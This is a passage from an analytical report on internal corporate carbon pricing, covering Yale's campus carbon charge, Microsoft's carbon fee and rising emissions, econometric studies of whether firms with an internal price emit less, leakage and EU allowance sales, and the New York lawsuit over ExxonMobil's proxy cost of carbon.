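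Many managers couldn't control the energy use they were responsible for. Yale's law school was responsible for Baker Hall but occupied only a quarter of it, and students lived in the rest. "When you don't have control, the incentives are hollow," one participant said. The university's central facilities office ran the heating in most buildings and could take weeks or months to deal with requests it considered minor. Betts House had its own energy contractor, who came the day after the building's staff called. Kroon's team asked the facilities office to turn the heating down over the winter break. The office refused because it feared the pipes would freeze, but it didn't tell the team, who spent time trying to work out why energy use was still high.

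About 90% of Yale's energy spending covers departments that don't pay their own energy bills. The carbon charge was the only thing these departments paid for using energy. When one of them used less, the university saved far more on fuel and power than the department received as a carbon rebate. Yale could therefore have created a much stronger incentive by making departments pay for their energy, even without a carbon price. Yale also probably had more easy savings left than a company whose divisions already pay for the energy they use, so the same charge probably wouldn't have the same results there.

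The clearest case of the carbon charge entering into a decision led to higher emissions. Yale's School of Art wanted to keep its studios open longer over the winter break. Its finance manager told the dean what the extra energy and carbon would cost, and the dean decided the students' work was worth it. A price is supposed to lead people to weigh cost against benefit in this way, so counting tonnes of carbon can miss some of its effects on decisions.

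Yale introduced a carbon charge across the campus in July 2017. Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Yale launches carbon charge for campus buildings and departments* (2017) reports that it applied to more than 250 buildings and nearly 70% of campus emissions. If managers in the pilot had acted mainly because they were getting attention, Brown and Phung expected the effect per building to be smaller under the campus-wide charge, because each manager would get less attention among 250 than among 20.

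### Microsoft's fee and what it buys

Microsoft's departments pay their carbon fee in real money. BusinessGreen's *Microsoft leads the way with innovative carbon fee model* says the original fee covered data centres, software labs, offices and air travel. Each year the company adds up its emissions and bills its business groups for their share. It spends the proceeds on energy efficiency, renewable power and carbon credits. Brown and Phung quote the manager who ran the programme as saying that "everything clicked" once the charge appeared on the company's profit and loss statement.

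Microsoft raised the fee to $15 a tonne in 2019 and later extended it to all Scope 3 emissions (those of its suppliers and customers). It dates the extension to 2020 in a 2022 account and to January 2021 in another report. In 2022 it redesigned the fee so that its rates better matched the cost of cutting each kind of emissions. It raised the rate for business travel to $100 a tonne from its next financial year, to help pay for lower-carbon aviation fuel, and planned further increases up to 2030.

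The $100 rate is high for an internal fee, but it applies to business travel, which made up only 1% of Microsoft's emissions in fiscal 2025. At about 200,000 tonnes, the charge would raise around $20m a year. Capital goods, which include the buildings and servers of new data centres, made up 45% of emissions.

Most of the visible results at Microsoft come from what the company buys with the fee's proceeds rather than from departments flying less or using less power to avoid the fee. GreentechLead's *Microsoft advances toward 2030 climate goals* reports that emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) have fallen 29.9% since 2020, and attributes the fall to purchases of carbon-free electricity and to the fee. But Microsoft's *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) says the company had used the fee to buy "environmental attributes", a category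 that includes renewable energy certificates. Microsoft could have bought the same certificates out of general funds without charging its departments.

Those purchases greatly affect Microsoft's emissions record. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) puts total emissions at 20.3 million tCO2e in fiscal 2025, up 25% from 16.2 million the year before and 58% from 2020. The company blames the construction of data centres and its decision to stop buying one type of renewable energy certificate. A certificate lets its owner count grid electricity as renewable. Day (2026) explains in *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* that the type Microsoft gave up is controversial because it doesn't directly encourage anyone to build new clean power.

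The end of these purchases probably explains more than half of the 25% rise. Emissions from purchased energy went from nearly 2% of Microsoft's total to 13%, accounting for about 2.4 million tonnes of the 4.1 million tonne increase. Yet Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reports that the company's electricity use grew by only 24%. Without the jump in purchased-energy emissions, Microsoft's total would have risen by about 10%. By the same reasoning, the certificates had made its earlier record look better than it was, and so had whatever part of the fee paid for them.

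Microsoft might have emitted still more without the fee, so even the part of the increase that comes from data centres doesn't show that the fee failed. The industry was growing very fast, and Google and Amazon also reported increases, of 18% and 16%. The rising total doesn't show that the fee was too low, either. If Microsoft had charged itself EPA's full $210 a tonne for the roughly 9 million tonnes from capital goods, the bill would have been about $1.9bn. Microsoft spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so it would probably have built most of them anyway, perhaps with less steel and cement.

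Between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's energy use grew by 168% and its revenue by 71%, while its reported emissions grew by 23%, so its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by more than a quarter. That fall can't be attributed to the carbon fee, because certificates and contracts for renewable power could have produced it on their own.

Microsoft estimates in its 2026 report that it would have emitted 34 million tonnes in fiscal 2025 without four measures: carbon-free electricity, sustainable fuels, more efficient Xbox consoles and lower-carbon Surface devices. The fee isn't one of the four, and the report's chapters on data centres, energy and carbon removal don't mention it. Microsoft may still charge the fee, which may have paid for some of the electricity and fuel. But the report would have been an obvious place to present any good evidence that charging departments had changed what they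 do.

A better test would be a decision that the fee could plausibly have changed. Day reports that Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to take power for a new data centre complex from a huge gas-fired plant due to be built in West Texas. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A fee of $15 a tonne would add about $6 per megawatt-hour, which is unlikely to deter a company short of power. A fee of $210 a tonne would add $84, enough to make many cleaner sources look cheap. Day doesn't report what carbon price, if any, Microsoft used when it compared its options.

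Day also reports that Microsoft has told its partners it will pull back from new deals to offset its emissions. Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, played down similar reports and told Trellis that there had been "no change" in the company's interest in long-term projects. If Microsoft signs fewer such deals, the fee could lose much of its effect even if every department keeps paying it.

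## Whether firms with an internal price emit less

No company can show directly what it would have emitted without its internal carbon price, so researchers have compared many firms with and without one. Their results range from large cuts to no effect. The best-supported finding is that emissions seem to grow slightly more slowly at firms with a price, though something other than the price may explain the difference.

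### A 15.7% fall in intensity

In *How does internal carbon pricing affect corporate environmental performance?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2022) used CDP data on 500 listed US firms and found that internal pricing reduced emissions by 13.5% per employee and 15.7% per unit of revenue. They argue that firms adopt a price to meet the expectations of investors and other outsiders, and that doing so then changes their environmental strategy.

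Both figures are emission intensities, and intensity can fall while total emissions rise. A firm that emits 100,000 tonnes on revenue of $500m has an intensity of 200 tonnes per million dollars. Each change below lowers that intensity by 15.7%.

| What the firm does | Revenue | Its emissions (tonnes) | Tonnes per $1m | Change in its total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up its plants | $500m | 84,300 | 168.6 | −15.7% |
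| Expands, mostly in cleaner products | $650m | 109,600 | 168.6 | +9.6% |
| Charges 18.6% more for the same goods | $593m | 100,000 | 168.6 | None |
| Hands a dirty process to a supplier | $500m | 84,300 | 168.6 | −15.7% |

Only the first change clearly helps the climate. In the last row, a supplier now emits the missing 15,700 tonnes, or fewer if it runs the process more cleanly. A firm whose intensity falls by 15.7% emits less in total only if its revenue grows by less than 18.6%, and many US companies grew faster than that over the eight years Zhu and colleagues studied. Their result is compatible with cuts in total emissions, but it doesn't establish that any firm's total fell.

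Byrd, Cooperman and Hickman (2020), in *Capital Budgeting and Climate Change*, studied companies in 45 countries from 2015 to 2018. As Lyu and colleagues summarise it, they found no significant effect of internal pricing on emission intensity across the whole sample, and a reduction only in industries with both high emissions and high capital costs. A shadow price should matter most in those industries, because one decision about a power station or a steelworks determines a lot of emissions. But researchers who find no overall effect and then test subgroups will sometimes find one by chance.

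### What "2.677 times" means

A University of Western Australia study of 57 firms from 2009 to 2021, *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026), reports much bigger cuts. After adopting a price, the firms reduced total emissions "by 2.677 times" compared with their pre-2014 levels, Scope 1 emissions by 2.351 times and Scope 2 by 0.326 times.

These numbers are probably regression coefficients in a unit such as millions of tonnes, because the Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures add up exactly to the total, as tonnes would and percentages wouldn't. They can't be multiples, since a firm that cut its emissions by one times their original level would emit nothing. If the phrase means that the firms divided their emissions by these numbers, dividing the total by 2.677 would have cut it by 63%, but dividing Scope 2 emissions by 0.326 would have tripled them. Converting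 the coefficients to percentages would require knowing the unit and how much the firms emitted to begin with.

If the unit is tonnes, a few large emitters could also account for much of the result. Suppose one of the 57 firms closed coal plants that emitted 20 million tonnes a year. The average cut across the sample would rise by about 350,000 tonnes, even if the other 56 firms did nothing. A comparison with the years before 2014 could also attribute the effects of other changes since then, such as cheaper renewable power, to the internal price. The study finds a larger effect among firms committed to renewable energy and abatement projects, but these firms might have cut their emissions without a price.

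### The largest study

Lyu and colleagues have the broadest sample and publish the most detail. They compare firms that use an internal price with firms that answered CDP's questionnaire but don't use one. They control for differences between countries and between industries in each year, and for each firm's previous emissions, debt, capital spending, cash and variability of earnings. The table gives their estimates for Scope 1 emissions, with the significance level in brackets where it is 10% or better.

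| Outcome | Having a price, one year later | Having a price, two years later | Higher price (log), one year later | Higher price (log), two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions growth | −0.051 (10%) | −0.058 (5%) | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Emission intensity | 0.056 | 0.078 | −0.034 (1%) | −0.038 |
| Total emissions (log) | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.015 (1%) | 0.026 |

The first row is the evidence for slower growth. Lyu and colleagues interpret it as a reduction of 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points in annual growth, about a quarter of the sample average of 0.229%. For a firm that emits 154,000 tonnes, a typical level in the sample, that would be about 80 tonnes a year.

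The true figure is probably larger. Half of the yearly changes in their data lie between −0.85% and +0.65%, but companies' emissions vary much more than that from year to year. They define their emissions variable as a logarithm, so they may have calculated the percentage change in the logarithm. The logarithm of 154,000 is about 12, so a 0.051% change in it corresponds to a change of about 0.6% in emissions, or a little over 900 tonnes, which is still small.

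The estimates for total emissions don't show that adopting a price reduces them. The regression predicts a firm's emissions largely from its earlier emissions, so it is nearly another test of emissions growth. Firms with a price emit 2.6% more than expected after one year and 5.2% more after two. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the margin of error easily includes a 0.6% reduction. But the only sign that adoption helps comes from a growth regression that has fewer observations (3,082 instead of 4,408 for the first year) and explains almost none of the variation in growth between firms.

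Having a price is also associated with slightly higher intensity, though again not significantly. This is hard to reconcile with the 15.7% reduction in Zhu and colleagues' study, although a reduction that built up over many years might not be visible after one or two.

Among firms with an internal price, a higher price predicts lower emissions intensity but slightly higher total emissions a year later. The coefficients, −0.034 for intensity and 0.015 for total emissions, imply that a doubled price goes with a fall in intensity of about 2% of the sample average and a rise in total emissions of about 1%. Lyu and colleagues write that a 1% higher price is associated with 3.4% lower intensity. This looks about a hundred times too large, because the price enters the regression as a logarithm. At that rate, doubling the price would go with a fall in intensity of about 90%.

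The two results are consistent if firms with higher prices also grew faster. A firm that plans to expand may choose a higher price because it expects larger carbon bills, so the results don't show that a high price makes a firm pollute more.

### Keen firms adopt prices

A gap of 0.6 percentage points could easily appear even if internal prices had no effect on emissions. For example, emissions might grow by 1% a year at firms that are keen to cut them and by 3% at other firms, whether or not they have a price. If 60% of the firms with a price are keen, but only 30% of those without one are, emissions grow by an average of 1.8% in the first group and 2.4% in the second.

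Lyu and colleagues' own results make this a serious worry. Firms with science-based targets or high environmental ratings are more likely to adopt a price, but the emissions regressions don't control for either. They also lack firm fixed effects, which would compare each firm with itself at other times. Controlling for a firm's previous emissions removes some of the lasting differences between firms, but probably not differences in how fast their emissions were already falling.

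A firm keen to cut emissions may also adopt a target, a price and a renewable power contract within a few years of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Assessing corporate climate action*, Klaaßen, Lohmüller and Steffen (2024) studied corporate climate policies in general from 2010 to 2022. They found only a weak link between individual policies and emissions, and some evidence that companies with a comprehensive mix did better on total emissions. If the combination matters most, researchers who record only the price will attribute the effects of the other policies to it.

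Comparisons between firms can also hide a real effect. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, imagine two identical firms. One pays a government carbon price, and the other voluntarily values emissions cuts at the same amount. Both make the same cuts, so a researcher who ignored the government's price would see no difference and conclude that the voluntary effort had achieved nothing.

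The opposite mistake is to credit the internal price with cuts in emissions that the law caused. This can happen when a firm copies the government's price, as Ford did with the EU permit price. Country averages only partly solve the problem, because a multinational's plants face different laws in different places.

The firms in the data are also not a random sample. Each firm decides whether to adopt a climate commitment, CDP decides which firms to survey, and those firms decide whether to answer and whether to let CDP publish their answers. Aldy and colleagues built their own database of targets from the public reports of 2,986 listed US companies and found that CDP's data had substantial omissions, especially in recent years. Lyu and colleagues chose other CDP respondents as their comparison group to reduce this problem. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not apply to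 companies that don't answer CDP's survey.

Even accurate emissions figures can mislead. Aldy and colleagues point out that a firm's emissions can fall because mergers and acquisitions change what it owns, or because its local electricity grid gets cleaner. A cleaner grid shouldn't much affect the Scope 1 results, but a firm that sells a cement plant will report lower direct emissions even if the new owner runs the plant as before.

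### Firms that use the price they publish

A published price that nobody uses can't reduce emissions, so an average across all firms with a price could hide cuts at the ones that use it. In 2016 CDP asked companies whether their price had affected business decisions, and whether they expected to build it into their targets. For EDHEC Climate Institute's *Internal Carbon Pricing*, researchers at the French business school used the answers to test for greenwashing. They looked at whether each firm's direct emissions per unit of revenue were lower two or three years later. (They give the final year as 2018 in one place and 2019 in another.)

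Disclosing a price was not detectably associated with lower intensity. Firms that said the price affected their decisions were more likely to have reduced their intensity, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers put more weight on their finding that firms intending to build the price into their targets were also more likely to have reduced their intensity.

The test included only companies that had an internal price, so it did not compare them with firms that had never considered one. However, having a target, rather than tying the price to it, may explain any difference in emissions. The firms also reported their own behaviour, and the test counted a 1% fall in emissions intensity the same as a 40% fall.

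Measuring emissions against revenue is a particular problem in this period because the oil price rose by more than half between 2016 and 2018. An oil company could have reduced its emissions per dollar of revenue without changing anything it did. Energy companies in the study were more likely than others to reduce their intensity. The analysis controls for whether a firm is in the energy sector, but not for how much each firm gained from higher prices.

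*The Impact of Internal Carbon Pricing on Corporate Carbon Performance* (Wang 2023) found that introducing a price doesn't necessarily lower carbon dioxide emissions overall, though it does reduce them through increased capital spending. This gives some support to the idea that how firms use a price matters more than whether they adopt one. If prices work through capital spending, Lyu and colleagues may slightly understate their effect, because they hold that spending constant.

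Lyu and colleagues argue that internal pricing isn't just a way to improve a company's image, because adoption is related to good governance and to the risks a firm faces from climate policy. This argument isn't convincing, since a company that mainly wanted to look green would also set climate targets and work on its environmental rating, and large emitters have the most criticism to deflect. The paper's finding that firms with a price allocate capital differently between divisions is better evidence that some managers take the price seriously.

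### A stricter test of net-zero pledges

Researchers have tested net-zero pledges with better methods than they have used for internal prices. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) studies pledges to reach net-zero emissions by around 2050. In its sample of nearly 2,000 large companies, the number with such a pledge rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024.

Dietz and Hastreiter avoid relying on firms that volunteer their data. Their main source covers about 1,500 companies from 2015 to 2023 and estimates the emissions of those that don't report. A second source covers about 200 of the largest emitters and divides emissions by physical output, such as tonnes of steel, so higher selling prices can't make a firm look cleaner. Because firms made their pledges in different years, they could compare each firm's emissions trend before and after its pledge with the trends of similar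 firms.

They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts. Most of the estimates were negative but imprecise, which is consistent with gradual reductions but also with small or zero effects. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, most clearly among firms that pledged early. These improvements often began before the pledge, so a simple comparison of firms with and without a pledge would have overstated its effect. Comparisons of firms with and without an internal price could easily have the same problem.

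A pledge for 2050 is also a weaker reason to act now than a price on this year's investments. Dietz and Hastreiter note that a firm can sincerely intend to reach net zero and still wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy. A shadow price of $50 gives the firm less reason to wait, because it applies to the plant the firm is about to build. The weak results for pledges are a reason to doubt large estimates of the effect of internal prices, but they don't show that prices have no effect.

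### No effect, slower growth or real cuts

Adopting an internal price probably doesn't usually lead to large emissions cuts within a year or two. The broadest study finds no fall in total emissions or emissions intensity after adoption, and the studies that report big effects either measure only intensity or give figures that are hard to interpret. The average effect could even be zero, since the slower growth in Lyu and colleagues' data could arise simply because firms already keen to cut emissions are the ones that adopt a price.

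But a working shadow price would also produce roughly this kind of slower growth. If a firm replaces 5% of its equipment each year, and the new equipment is 20% cleaner than it would have been without the price, the firm's annual emissions growth is only about one percentage point lower. Large projects can also take several years to plan and build, so much of the effect would come after the two years that Lyu and colleagues examine. Their estimate could therefore plausibly reflect a real effect, but it's too fragile to establish one.

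The most plausible reading is that an internal price does little at most firms but produces real emission cuts at those that use it in large investment decisions. Byrd and colleagues' result for capital-intensive industries, the EDHEC survey and Wang's result all support this reading, though none is strong evidence alone. All three could also reflect the kind of firm that takes a price seriously rather than the price's own effect. Lyu and colleagues don't estimate separate emission effects for internal fees and shadow prices, and shadow prices are much more common in their sample, so their average estimates can't rule out a substantial effect from fees.

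### How to run a better test

Dietz and Hastreiter's methods would be a good start. Researchers would need to know when each firm began using its price, which decisions the price applied to and what governments already charged for emissions at each site. They would also need data on total emissions and emissions per unit of physical output for several years before and after the price was introduced, adjusted for plants the firm bought or sold.

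That would still leave the problem that firms choose when to adopt. An outside event that pushed some firms to adopt or drop a price, without otherwise affecting their emissions, would help. The 2017 announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement comes close, since US firms became less likely to use a price afterwards. But it could also have made them less willing to cut emissions in other ways, so a later rise in their emissions wouldn't isolate the effect of the internal price.

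A large company could avoid this by choosing at random which of its divisions face the price first. The trial would have to be much bigger than Yale's. If emissions growth typically varies by 20 percentage points between divisions, the company would need about 250 divisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points, and nearly 1,600 for a difference of two points. Few companies have that many divisions, so several companies would probably have to run the trial together, or use individual sites and follow them for years.

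A firm with a shadow price can run an easier check on its own records. It can re-rank every investment proposal from the past five years with the carbon price set to zero and count how often a different project would have won. This would miss proposals that managers improved or never submitted because they knew about the price. But if the count is zero, the price hasn't changed any choice between the projects that reached the decision stage.

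## Whether a firm can be held to a costly price

An internal price costs a firm nothing unless it changes which projects the firm chooses. When it does, the firm has higher costs than a rival that doesn't use one. In the earlier example, the firm that builds Plant B instead of Plant A spends an extra $25m, or about $2.5m a year over the plant's life. A competitor with a plant like A can use that $2.5m to undercut the firm, shareholders can question the extra spending, and the next chief executive can choose a plant like A next time.

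### What adopters earn

Firms with an internal carbon price are slightly less profitable than firms without one. Lyu and colleagues find that these firms' return on assets (operating profit divided by total assets) is 0.052 percentage points lower, and their operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) is 0.403 percentage points lower. They measure profit quarterly, so an average firm with $10bn of assets would earn about $178m a quarter instead of $183m, or just under 3% less. The gap is about the same one period later, though the paper calls the periods quarters in its method and years in its results.

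Lyu and colleagues call this a decline after adoption, but they compare firms that have a price with firms that don't, so they would get the same result if the adopters had always earned less. Firms with higher prices also aren't any less profitable than firms with lower ones. If the price were causing the loss, a firm using $200 a tonne should usually lose more than a similar firm using $5.

They also find no significant difference in share returns, and suggest that investors had already allowed for the lower profits. Investors may equally have paid no attention. A lasting 3% fall in profit should cause a single drop of roughly 3% in the share price, which is hard to detect in monthly returns.

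Their evidence on investment is better because it compares each firm with itself over time. Using data on the divisions of 155 to 261 US companies a year, they find that a firm with an internal price directs less of its capital spending to divisions with a high return on assets. For a division whose return is one standard deviation higher, the shift equals about a quarter of average capital spending. But one standard deviation is 51 percentage points, a very large gap between two divisions of one company. For a ten-point gap, the shift is only about 5% of average capital spending.

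We would expect this pattern if managers were passing over profitable but dirty projects. However, the data don't show which divisions are dirty, so the money may not have gone to cleaner ones. The shift also need not be costly, because a division can earn a high return on its old plants and have few good ideas for new ones.

Ma and Kuo (2021) found the opposite effect on profit. According to Lyu and colleagues, Ma and Kuo studied 132 multinationals in Europe, North America and Asia and found that using an internal price raised return on assets by 1.1%. If that means 1.1 percentage points a year, the gain is very large, about 15% of the average return in Lyu and colleagues' sample. If it means 1.1% of the existing return, the gain is smaller than the loss that Lyu and colleagues report.

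Differences between the samples could explain much of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues studied firms in 54 markets, and when they analysed countries separately, they found a statistically significant loss only in the United States and Turkey. A smaller group of multinationals could easily show a different result. Profitable multinationals may also adopt a price because they can afford one. Some firms may really have gained, by finding the kind of waste that BP and Yale found. But nobody needs to hold a firm to a price that only uncovers waste, because the savings cover its cost.

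Having an internal price probably costs a firm little on average, whichever study is more accurate. This is mildly discouraging, because a small cost is what we would expect if most prices rarely changed a decision.

### What rivals take back

Suppose a firm gives up 100 units of output because of its internal price. Rivals replace 70 of them, and their output is 20% dirtier. They add 70 × 1.2 = 84 units' worth of harm, so the net cut is 16. In general, if rivals replace a share *r* of the lost output and do *k* times as much harm per unit, the part of the cut that survives is

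$$1-rk$$

| Share that rivals replace | Rivals' harm per unit | Net cut per 100 units given up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% higher | 70 |
| 70% | Half as high | 65 |
| 70% | The same | 30 |
| 70% | 20% higher | 16 |
| 90% | 20% higher | −8 |

In the last row, the firm's restraint makes the harm worse.

Leakage of 84% also lowers what the firm should be willing to pay to cut its own emissions. Each tonne it cuts by giving up output reduces global emissions by only 0.16 tonnes, so a cost of $30 per tonne cut by the firm is $187.50 per tonne cut globally. That is below EPA's damage estimate of $210, but if the firm's cost were $40 a tonne, the global figure would be $250.

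How much rivals replace depends on how they and their customers respond to a higher market price. For a firm that is small relative to its market,

$$r=\frac{\varepsilon_s}{\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_d}$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is the percentage by which rivals raise output when the price rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If rivals produce 0.7% more and customers buy 0.3% less, rivals replace 70% of the lost output. If rivals can manage only 0.1% more, because they lack spare capacity, permits or skilled staff, they replace 25%.

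Leakage is also much smaller when a firm cleans up its production instead of shrinking. Suppose the firm builds Plant B, raises its prices to cover the cost and loses 10% of its sales to rivals that run plants like A. Its emissions fall by 82,000 tonnes, from 100,000 to 18,000. The rivals' emissions rise by 10,000 tonnes, which offsets about 12% of the firm's cut and leaves a net cut of 72,000 tonnes.

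When a firm sells a dirty plant, the buyer may run it exactly as before. *Do carbon markets undermine private climate initiatives?* (Akey, Appel and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2023 studies, by Duchin, Gao and Xu and by Berg, Ma and Streitz, which show that firms under pressure over their environmental record may sell polluting assets to owners who face less pressure. An internal price could encourage such sales, because it makes a dirty plant look less valuable to its owner than to a buyer who doesn't price carbon.

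### When the total is capped

Under a government cap, a firm that emits less can sell its spare permits. Akey and colleagues tested whether firms do this in the EU's Emissions Trading System. They used records of emissions and permit trades from 2008 to 2020 to compare firms that publicly committed to cutting emissions with similar firms that didn't.

After making a commitment, firms emitted 21,000 to 35,000 fewer tonnes a year, or 9% to 15% of the sample average. Their net sales of allowances then rose by an estimated amount about three times the fall in emissions, although both estimates are imprecise enough that the true amounts could be equal. Akey and colleagues found no evidence that these firms cancelled allowances instead of selling them, yet the firms' environmental ratings improved.

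Akey and colleagues conclude that the sales entirely offset the cuts. That's a little too strong, because the trades show only that allowances changed hands, not that the buyers used them. Since 2019 the EU has also held back allowances from its auctions when too many are in circulation, so an allowance left unused for years may reduce later supply. The data cover only the first two years of that rule. Still, a firm that sells its spare allowances can't assume that its cuts have lowered Europe's emissions.

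These commitments were targets, not internal prices, but the same logic applies. If allowances cost €70 a tonne and a firm uses a shadow price of €100, it will make cuts that cost up to €30 a tonne more than the allowances they free. The firm bears that extra cost, yet total emissions may not change. Cancelling the freed allowances would make total emissions fall, but the typical firm in the study would forgo roughly €1.5m to €2.5m a year at an allowance price of €70.

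### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

Leakage matters only if a firm applies its price. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, alleging that the company had told investors it used one carbon cost while its planners used lower ones or none. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, the judge, Ostrager (2019), traces the dispute to 2013, when two investors submitted shareholder proposals asking how the company planned for climate change and climate policy. They withdrew the proposals in return for two reports, which ExxonMobil published in March 2014.

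The reports described a "proxy cost of carbon", which represented everything governments might do to restrict emissions. In developed countries it would approach $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040. In wealthier developing countries such as China and Mexico it would reach about $30 by 2040. ExxonMobil published no figures for other years. According to White & Case's *Trial Concludes Exxon New York Climate Change Investor Fraud Case* (2019), the company said it applied the proxy cost "rigorously and consistently".

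Inside the company, one team used the proxy cost to forecast demand for energy. Stricter climate policy reduces demand, which lowers the forecast oil price that planners used to judge new projects. A separate team produced a second set of figures, called greenhouse gas costs, which were generally lower than the proxy cost and which planners could enter as a project expense. The company sent these figures to about 150 business units in a confidential planning guide, with instructions for planners to replace the defaults if they had better local information.

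In Alberta, where ExxonMobil extracts oil from tar-like sands, planners replaced the guide's figures with the province's actual tax, which covered only part of a site's emissions and was set at a lower rate. New York objected that they also projected this tax far into the future without any increase, while the company was telling the public to expect much tougher policy by 2040. Rex Tillerson, the former chief executive, testified that Alberta's government didn't want to put the oil sands out of business.

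ExxonMobil replied that every project already reflected the proxy cost through the oil price. That is true, but a lower oil price doesn't have the same effect as an internal carbon price. If one oil field emits 0.1 tonnes per barrel and another emits 0.02, a charge of $80 a tonne costs the first field $8 a barrel and the second $1.60, which favours the cleaner one. If climate policy instead lowers the forecast oil price by $5, both fields lose $5 a barrel. The company becomes less likely to drill either, but it has no new reason to prefer the cleaner field.

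New York had some good evidence of confusion. At the 2016 shareholder meeting, Tillerson said the price of carbon went into all the company's economic models for investment decisions, adding, "So we choose to put it in as a cost." Rodger Reed, an analyst at Wells Fargo, wrote that ExxonMobil placed a proxy cost of $20 to $80 on all its future developments. Ostrager accepted that Reed had apparently mistaken the proxy cost for a project expense, but didn't think this should have affected his overall view of the shares.

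The state had more trouble showing that the difference mattered. Its expert took 27 internal models and replaced the project costs with the proxy cost. None of the projects became unprofitable, and the average rate of return was still 12.7%. The exercise was also seriously flawed, because the expert admitted that he didn't understand some of the models, and at least 19 of the 27 weren't used for investment decisions. Even without these flaws, it would have tested only whether each project still made money. A carbon price can also change which of two profitable projects a firm picks.

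### What the court decided

On 10 December 2019, after a 12-day trial, Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil on both remaining claims. The state had already dropped two fraud claims that required proof of intent. The remaining two, under New York's investor-protection laws, required only a false or misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. He found that ExxonMobil had disclosed both kinds of cost by 2014, and that no reasonable investor would trade on guesses about regulatory costs 20 or 30 years away.

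No investor testified that they had been misled. The state's other expert linked a fall in the share price to a January 2016 news report that California was investigating the company. Ostrager answered that an investigation is bad news for a company whether or not it has done anything wrong.

His finding about reasonable investors seems too narrow. Two shareholders gave up their proposals in exchange for these reports, so at least some investors based a decision on what ExxonMobil would disclose. But this isn't enough for the state to win its case, because one of the two shareholders, Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital, testified that she believed the company had published the reports in good faith and kept its side of the agreement.

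Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that nothing in his ruling absolved ExxonMobil of responsibility for its emissions. He did not decide whether its carbon costs were sensible forecasts or had ever changed an investment. He refused to hold that planners should have applied the default costs uniformly or replaced them with the proxy cost. In its 2014 report, ExxonMobil had promised only to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate", and it gave no dollar figures. A company that describes its internal price this loosely will rarely act in a way that contradicts the description.

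A separate investor lawsuit in Texas also failed. The investors accused ExxonMobil of, among other things, leaving carbon costs out of its reserve valuations (Reuters, 2026). According to *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), by the company's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, a judge refused in 2023 to let investors sue as a group over ExxonMobil's climate accounting because the alleged misstatements hadn't affected the share price. In May 2026 a jury cleared the company of the remaining claims, which concerned the value of its Canadian oil and Rocky Mountain gas.

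Massachusetts is still pursuing its own case. It sued in 2019 under a consumer-protection law, alleging that ExxonMobil deceived consumers as well as investors, so the New York ruling doesn't settle it. The state's highest court let the case go ahead in 2022, and the two sides were arguing over access to evidence in April 2026 (Climate Litigation Database, *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*). Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reported in October that the state's filings include previously undisclosed internal documents. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), a campaigner's newsletter, leads with testimony about how the company promoted its algae biofuel research. Even a win for Massachusetts might therefore establish little about internal carbon prices.

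### How a price disappears

A firm can abandon an internal price without anyone outside noticing. CDP's count of companies with a price rose by 359 between 2023 and 2024, but that is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many companies dropped theirs. The rise would be the same if 700 companies had adopted a price and 341 had dropped one.

The relative fall in use among US firms after the 2017 Paris announcement is similarly ambiguous, because US firms may have abandoned their internal prices or foreign firms may have adopted them faster. To measure abandonment, researchers would need to follow individual firms over time and separate those that abandoned a price from those that merely stopped reporting one.

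A firm can weaken its internal price without changing the published figure. If inflation is 3%, a shadow price that stays at $49 for ten years loses about a quarter of its value. Managers can also exempt more projects, or assume that a plant will run for fewer years.

### What could bind a firm

Disclosure rules are the most advanced. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards most countries outside the United States use, has a climate disclosure standard for financial years starting in 2024 or later. According to Lyu and colleagues, a company must report whether and how it uses an internal carbon price in decisions, and the price per tonne. The standard has legal force only where a government adopts it. If it had applied to ExxonMobil in 2014, the company would probably have had to explain how its project costs differed from the proxy cost, and give figures for both.

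A disclosure rule requires a firm to report its price truthfully but does not stop it from lowering that price. A company that cuts its price from $50 to $5 complies by reporting $5. Stricter disclosure may discourage firms from having a price at all, since a precise statement is easier to challenge in court than a vague one such as "where appropriate".

Outside assurance could at least establish whether managers apply the price. Financial auditors already look at carbon costs in one narrow setting, when a company tests whether an asset has lost value. US accounting rules require the assumptions in that test to be reasonable in relation to those the company uses in its own planning. PwC, ExxonMobil's auditor, considered this requirement for a gas plant at Mobile Bay in the Gulf of Mexico, and agreed that the company didn't need to include greenhouse gas costs in 2015. But an audit of the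 accounts doesn't show whether the price affected which projects the firm chose. To find that out, an outsider would have to re-rank the firm's past proposals without the price, as the firm can do itself. New York's expert attempted something similar and had trouble telling which models had informed a decision, so the firm would need to record this from the start.

A firm can give managers a reason to care about an internal price that moves no money by tying their pay to it. Suppose the manager who chooses between Plants A and B gets a bonus of 1% of the plant's yearly profit. Plant B lowers that profit by about $2.5m, which reduces the bonus by about $25,000 a year. If the firm instead calculates the bonus after deducting $49 for every tonne emitted, Plant B saves $3.9m in notional charges and the bonus is about $14,000 higher than with Plant A. This works only if the board doesn't change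 the formula, and a manager whose bonus shrinks will ask for an exemption, as Shell's business units asked for more allowances.

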